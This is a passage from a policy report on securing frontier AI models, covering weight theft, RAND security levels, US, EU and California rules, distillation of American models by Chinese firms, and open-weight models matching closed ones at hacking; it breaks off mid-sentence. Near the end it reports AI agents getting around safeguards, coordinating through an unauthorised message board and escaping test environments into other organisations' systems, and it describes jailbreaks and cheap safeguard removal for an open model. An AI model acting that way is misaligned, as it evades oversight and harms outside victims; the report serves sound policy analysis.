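| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 62,500 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 625 |

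A limit of one megabit per second might suit an internal research model with a few hundred users, but not Fable 5, which has far more. Anthropic could serve more users by running a thousand copies, each behind its own limit, but an intruder who reached all thousand could take a different piece from each and steal all the weights in 2.2 hours. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some said they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

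Even 93 days may not be long enough to discover a theft. According to RAND, the most advanced intruders usually remain in a network for years before anyone finds them. The limit is most useful together with monitoring, because it gives the developer three months instead of two hours to notice an unusual flow of data.

A cap on the network does not stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive, or protect a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. It does not stop an intruder from using the model where it is, or a customer from training another model on its answers. It also gives little protection to research secrets, which can be very small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can give away a valuable training method in a brief conversation.

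### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that developers and their critics use to discuss weight security. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably withstand, and RAND suggested measures for each.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who used what |
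| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection like that for top secret material |

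The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much effort a state puts into an attack. RAND's SL4 covers operations that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and its SL5 covers the handful they care about most. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 operation to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND judged that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It is hardest to reach for models that customers use, because those have to run on machines reachable from the internet. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by designing their isolated network for training and internal use. Their design could protect a model that Anthropic had not yet released, but not Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which share the same weights.

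RAND's scale summarizes expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

The lists may also be out of date. RAND assumed that only state hackers had access to large numbers of zero-days, which is one reason SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL3 for only two. Since then, Mythos Preview has found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks. A criminal group with a comparable model would be more dangerous than RAND assumed, so a developer that has adopted every SL3 measure may no longer be safe from criminals. Developers can use the same models to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, which offsets some of this risk.

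### What the US government has asked for

The Biden administration's last export rule on AI, published in January 2025, covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries and would have had to meet security conditions for storing them abroad. Licensing does not prevent theft, so the rule would have protected weights from thieves mainly through the storage conditions, and it would have done little for weights kept in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

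The Trump administration preferred cooperation. Its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for the high-security AI data centres that the military and intelligence agencies use. These data centres should be able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly SL5. Neither recommendation imposed a duty on developers.

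Little has come of either in public. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering. Executive Order 14409 lists protection from theft by adversaries among its aims, but none of its instructions to agencies sets a standard for guarding weights. Officials do not appear to have published the data centre standards. The most visible federal effort to protect AI companies' secrets is an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026, which deals with Chinese companies copying models through their outputs. Agencies may be giving developers more help in private, since a warning about a particular foreign operation would normally be secret.

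### The European Union's duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the dropped American rule. The duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

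The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail in its safety and security chapter. A company that signs must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The company must also consider other attackers it can expect, given what its models can do. For a model like Mythos 5, a company could hardly leave out foreign intelligence services, but the Code does not require it to show that it could defeat them.

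Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. The Act still binds companies that do not sign, and they must show in some other way that they comply. According to METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, the Code commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework that goes beyond best practice. METR based a template framework on both the Code and California's law, so companies could probably use one set of documents for both.

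Signatories must also tell the Commission's AI Office about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. They must report a theft even if it has harmed no one.

### California's law and the quiet theft

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

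The law does not specify whether "unreleased" refers to the weights or to the model. Fable 5 is a released model, but Anthropic has never released its weights. Applying the word to the weights, which would cover Fable 5, makes more sense, because otherwise the law would stop requiring a developer to describe its protections when the model was released and became most widely used.

A developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping that promise. A company that promises SL4 and falls short could face a penalty, which gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague.

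Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If foreign spies copied a model and used it for a year to break into government networks without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to tell the state, even if it knew about the theft from the first day.

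A financial attack could also fall outside the reporting rule. The law separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but for cyberattacks the definition requires the model to have acted with "no meaningful human oversight". If criminals directed a stolen model throughout a $2 billion bank robbery, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the incident. Leaving property damage out of the reporting rule seems deliberate, because the law's section on whistleblowers has a wider definition that includes thefts that damage property.

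In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed closing this gap in a plan for regulating advanced AI that treats any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. That is a better rule because the authorities can do the most good just after a theft, when they can warn likely victims and perhaps trace the thieves. By the time someone is hurt, the copy may have spread. A confidential report would put little burden on an honest developer.

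New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own protections while giving officials the means to check their claims. The checking is still the weaker part of this approach. A newer Californian law creates a class of government-approved auditors but does not require developers to hire one, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). In September Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent checks mandatory.

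### What developers have claimed

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 Security Standard to its newest model and described the measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company committed to being highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the model's weights. An outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), quotes the company's list of these attackers, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover a state programme that targeted Anthropic specifically and used new techniques.

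That exclusion was candid and consistent with RAND's view of what was achievable, but such a programme is the threat officials worry about most. The June export control order was based on fear of foreign military intelligence, yet it did not require Anthropic to protect the weights better, even though an intelligence service would have gained far more from stealing them than from a subscription.

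The outside review also criticised Anthropic for setting no measurable security threshold and scored it 10% on that criterion. The criticism is fair, because "highly protected" is hard to test. But a precise threshold would be difficult to justify, since nobody has good data on how often state hackers succeed against defences like these.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Its security now has to protect against insiders, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, and names RAND's SL4 as a goal. This recommendation is weaker than a promise to reach SL4 by a certain date.

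Outsiders put the leading companies lower. On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. A second summary of the same story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both below SL3. A company below SL3 may not be able to keep out a capable criminal gang or a dishonest employee.

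The sources are anonymous, but other estimates are similar. In the talk *Security*, the leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft guessed that most AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. These estimates may rest on some of the same conversations within a small field, so together they are weaker evidence than three separate inspections would be.

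### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

There is no publicly known case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model from its developer. RAND counted one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the weights leaked from people who had received them legitimately. This supports Anthropic's decision to give Glasswing partners only remote access.

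There have been lesser breaches. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and reportedly read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an incident that closely resembles the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a login key. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip and reported that nobody had taken weights.

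The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer might not notice a theft, and if it did, California's law might not require a report. Even where a report is required, as under the European Code, the authorities can keep it confidential.

### Is state-grade security worth the cost?

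RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the levels below it, and SL5 goes further. Under Thiergart and colleagues' design, researchers who study a model's inner workings would have to do so inside an enclave, using only approved code. Two enclaves could not exchange large files over a network, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives between them. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, as developers increasingly do. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange updates by courier once a day, but call the idea speculative.

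The rules would also make it harder for outside scientists to examine the models. Strict vetting could exclude some of the foreign researchers American companies depend on, including some who work on making models safe.

The benefit of strict security depends partly on how long a thief would otherwise have to wait for a similar model. Suppose that strict security slows a developer's research by 10%, or 1.2 months a year, and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If a stolen model would put a rival six months ahead, the security prevents an average loss of 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 months a year, slightly less than the 1.2 months of lost research. If the stolen model would put the rival a year ahead, the security prevents an average loss of 1.8 months and is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but six months is close to recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed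 ones on cyber tasks.

By that measure, the case for SL5 is weak for a model like Fable 5, which others will soon match. But the measure leaves out the damage a hostile government or criminal group could do with the model in those six months, before defenders have patched their software. That damage falls mostly on banks, hospitals and other outsiders, so a developer weighing only its own interests will spend too little on security. This is also an argument for a legal minimum, which neither the US government nor California has set.

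The case for protecting weights is stronger for models that developers have not released. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research. A thief could use that company's model to build better ones, so the advantage it gave might grow instead of fading after six months. Unreleased models are also easier to isolate because they have no public customers.

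It therefore seems sensible to aim for SL4 on released models and prepare for SL5 on the most advanced internal ones. Preparation has to start early because secure buildings and chips take years to design and make. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and hope to make that possible by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the most valuable model to steal could exist before the defences are ready.

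## Copying through outputs, and the spread of open-weight models

A competitor that cannot steal a model's weights can still train its own model on that model's answers. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models on a large scale. Several of the six publish their own models' weights, so a skill they copy or develop can soon reach anyone with enough hardware to run the models. By the end of the autumn, open-weight models had roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos models on some hacking tests.

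### What the agencies alleged

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their joint advisory that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

| Company | Period | Some of the models copied | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | Reasoning and specialised skills for R1 and V3 |
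| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Coding and mathematics for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and unsupervised work for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

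The agencies said the companies reached these models through several channels at once. They got around the American developers' ban on users in certain countries by using "transfer stations", grey-market resellers who forward requests and hide their origin. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among staff, and if a provider blocked one channel, their software switched to another. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

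American developers had made similar accusations in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described an attack on Gemini using 100,000 queries. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The September advisory added the lists of models and a detailed description of the methods.

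Some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after R1 and V3 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can use without a false account. The central accusation is still credible because three developers had separately described such campaigns, but the individual entries may be unreliable.

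The "billions of tokens" would also be a small share of a model's training data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion copied ones would be less than 0.1%. They could still matter a great deal, because developers use small sets of very good examples late in training to teach a model to reason and use tools. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for Claude Sonnet 4's output, ten billion tokens cost $150,000. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data. DeepSeek probably paid little for that data, while the American developers had paid a lot to build the models that produced it. DeepSeek had acknowledged that the $5.6 million left out its earlier research and experiments.

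The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the state organised it, which would be a much more serious charge.

China's embassy had called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Neither SecureWorld nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported any reply from the six companies to the September advisory.

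### How one model learns from another's answers

The copier collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to make those answers likely.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If the prompt is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to *y*ₙ, training tries to minimise the student's loss:

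Loss = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would write the teacher's whole answer word for word, so a more likely answer has a lower loss.

Suppose an answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. Training adjusts the student's weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. If the probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.63, and the chance that the student produces exactly this answer rises from 9% to 53%. Over millions of answers, the student picks up patterns that many of them share and can apply them to prompts the teacher never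 received.

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can use the probabilities the original model gave to every token, including those it did not choose. An outsider usually sees only the finished text and so learns less from each answer.

Copiers want a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, partly because it contains more information than the answer alone. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning shows how to solve similar problems. Providers restrict access to this reasoning, and the agencies accused DeepSeek of prompting models to write it out anyway.

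### What the copy inherits

Distillation works best for what appears often in the collected answers, such as a writing style or a way of solving common problems. It works less well for skills that the prompts rarely cover, and for long tasks in which a model has to try something, see it fail and try something else. A finished exploit, for example, contains little information about the failed attempts that led to it. A developer can train a model to keep trying after failures by letting it practise on real programs and rewarding success, but a copier needs its own chips and test environments to do this.

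British and American government testers tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it turned none of them into an exploit that lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap.

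The suggestion is plausible. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Fable's classifiers pass hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Moonshot would have had trouble copying Fable's best exploit writing. Moonshot also had little time, because the export control order meant that Fable was available for only about 18 days before K3's release on 16 July. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less effort into teaching K3 to hack. Z.ai, which the agencies also accuse of copying, released a model in August that could write complete exploits.

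The student model can easily end up without the teacher's safeguards. Classifiers run on the original developer's computers, so the copier never receives them. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests by imitating the teacher's refusals, but the copier can delete those refusals from the training data. In April, Kratsios warned that copiers could "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, ASIS International reported.

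Several Chinese open-weight models have weak safeguards. The safety group SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends, and it refused none of them (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either. This is weak evidence about distillation, because a developer that has never copied another model can also leave safeguards out.

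### Is it theft?

In a cable, the State Department accused the Chinese companies of stealing American intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The three agencies were more careful in the summary of their advisory, referring to "extraction" and broken terms of use.

"Theft" is a poor description of copying a model through its outputs. A developer whose weights are stolen has lost control of an exact copy of its model. When a competitor copies the model's answers instead, the weights are still secret, and the developer may even have collected subscription fees from the copier. The developer mainly loses part of its lead. "Fraud" seems a fair word for opening thousands of accounts under false names.

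The law is less clear. American developers' terms of use usually forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models, so breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. But that claim would be hard to enforce against a company in China that bought its access from a reseller. Copyright offers little help, because American law protects only work with a human author, which excludes most text a model writes by itself, and developers generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers.

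A trade secrets claim looks stronger. Federal law forbids obtaining a secret through misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. Using a false name to copy a model through its outputs has elements of both. A court would also have to decide whether answers that a company sells to millions of customers contain a secret.

Prosecutors might try the main federal law against hacking, but the Supreme Court read that law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Breaking a website's terms is probably not enough to violate it, though getting back in after a ban might be. Even unlawful copying is not always theft in the legal sense. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Court held that bootleg Elvis Presley records, although they infringed copyright, did not count as stolen under a federal law against transporting stolen goods.

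CyberScoop points out that American AI companies also face lawsuits, from authors, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained models on their work illegally. The Chinese companies' case is different because they allegedly used false accounts and evaded blocks. But a developer that defends training on other people's writing without permission is in an awkward position when it calls training on its own model's output theft.

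### Catching a copier

The first of the agencies' three recommendations to American AI companies was to look for suspicious accounts, such as those that use far more than their subscription suggests or reach their maximum usage on the first day. Anthropic's figures from February show why this is difficult. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The campaign becomes obvious only when someone compares many accounts.

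The accounts may also be spread across several companies, so the agencies want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they see, which would mean exchanging information about customers with direct competitors. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

The agencies also advised companies to alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. A provider could, for example, shorten the reasoning or vary the style to make the answers less useful for training another model. Secrecy makes sense because a copier who learned of the change would switch to another account. But an honest customer who uses the model heavily could also get the worse answers and would have no way of knowing. The agencies wanted companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such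 changes, which assumes that companies can distinguish these users from copiers.

These recommendations are not binding. Commentators in Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan would frighten Chinese companies, and the September advice has much the same weakness, since it makes copying harder but imposes no penalty. The November rule on remote access to chips may hinder copiers more, because a company that has collected billions of tokens still needs a lot of computing power to train a student model on them.

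### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models would keep improving even with perfect protection against copying, because their developers also do their own research and read other people's. Defenders mainly need to know how much time they have between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and the first open-weight model with the same skill.

In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in general ability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many tests into one score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first public closed model to score at least that much was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days before his comparison. The gap was 64 days when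 Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December 2026. He counted only models that the public can use, which excludes the Mythos models, so his three-month figure is a poor guide to when an open-weight model would match one of them.

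Epoch AI's October estimate is more relevant because it covers only cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used the same index of hacking benchmarks on which Epoch AI had earlier found Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, got a score that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

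AISI's July estimate of four to seven months combined two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only kept up with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing during a long task.

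All these estimates could be too low if developers train their models to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the nine public ones, but eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. That comparison covered general ability and is older than the others.

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. Adding each estimate to that date gives a rough forecast of when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview.

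| Estimate | What it measures | Gap | Forecast for matching Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, public models only | 3 months | Early July 2026 |
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Lee and Barry | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

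The later dates seemed more likely, because Mythos Preview had been such an unusually large step forward in writing exploits.

### Open models catch up with Mythos

In July, open-weight models were still behind. Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, could not write a complete exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had succeeded in three.

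GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap in writing exploits. Z.ai announced it in August but at first held back the weights to finish safety work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi). On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of the public.

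*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, given known flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had both scored zero. One researcher also left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

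Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to portray a free competitor as dangerous. But others reached similar conclusions. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks from Epoch AI's Firefox experiment that let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords once a user loads a page. Those attacks started from published fixes, which is easier than finding new flaws.

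Z.ai's safety work seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

By November, open-weight models had also caught up in attacking networks. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three new simulations with stronger defences than The Last Ones. The two performed about equally well, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that one of the networks had antivirus software on every machine and had weaker login methods disabled. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test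 but used Kimi as Moonshot offers it to customers, and Kimi refused nothing. A successful attack cost about $42. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and just under five months after it launched Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so by this measure an open-weight model had probably passed Mythos Preview by 4 November. GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits a month or two earlier. Both dates are within the range that AISI's July estimate implied, even though the step was unusually large.

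Moonshot had tried to avoid part of this result. Before releasing the weights, it measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's success on AISI's networks suggests that its other hacking skills remained largely intact, perhaps because an intruder can do a lot with stolen passwords and existing tools. Anyone with the weights can also try to restore the model's exploit-writing ability through further training.

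Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a useful head start of roughly five to seven months, during which Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This fits the IMF staff's view that containment is only temporary. The leading closed models have since improved, so defenders with access to them still have better tools than an attacker with a downloaded model.

### The dispute over open weights

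The review framework officials completed in August does not cover open-weight models. The administration has reportedly been interested in extending it to them, and companies wrote letters in July and August defending open weights. Both sides have serious security arguments.

A defender with an open-weight model can search private code for flaws without sending the code to another company. The defender can also adapt the model to its own systems, and nobody else can change or withdraw it. A downloaded model would have kept working in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Open-weight models may also help when a closed model's safeguards hinder defensive work, as happened when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in.

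Price matters too, especially for small organisations and poorer countries. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was less capable.

Criminals benefit from the same low prices and the same certainty that nobody can cut them off. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, so the best time to test an open-weight model is before release. In that respect, a review would be more valuable for open-weight models than for the closed ones the framework covers.

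The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If officials had asked Amazon to hold Ergo back, attackers could have downloaded Kimi instead, and American defenders would have lost a domestic alternative. A review of American open-weight models would improve security only when one of them could do something dangerous that no downloadable model could already do. Comparing a model with those already available would be a better threshold for review than an absolute level of hacking skill, because it would exempt models that add little to the danger.

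Any wider arrangement would need Chinese developers to cooperate. They have shown some caution. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. Moonshot also offered K3 and K3.1 Pro as online services 11 days before the date it set for publishing each model's weights. In July that was long enough for British and American testers to examine K3 and publish their findings before the weights were due. But 11 days is far too short for software makers to fix the flaws such a model can find, since they normally get 90 days to fix a single reported flaw.

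## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Theft, copying and published weights all give people other than the developer access to a model's abilities. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models they still controlled had broken into other organisations' computers. Officials and legislators paid more attention to how developers manage their own models, as well as to who else might get hold of them. The White House arranged a voluntary agreement, which six companies signed in September. Members of Congress proposed binding laws, but none had passed by early December.

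### Break-ins without a thief

Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July had got around safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

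Restricting who could use these models would not have prevented the break-ins, because the developers were running the models themselves. Some security measures help with both problems. An isolated network, for example, makes it hard for a thief to copy weights out and for a model to reach the internet. But vetting customers and blocking jailbreaks have little effect on what happens inside a developer's own test systems.

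Wiener and two other state legislators, who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, called on the leading companies to slow down until safety research catches up. They wanted an agreement that outsiders could verify. The White House also chose an agreement between companies, but its accord did not limit the pace of development.

### What the six companies signed

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In an order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as the new name for artificial intelligence, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, though the White House now lists his company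 as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

The accord is two pages long, and Mascellino describes four layers of control:

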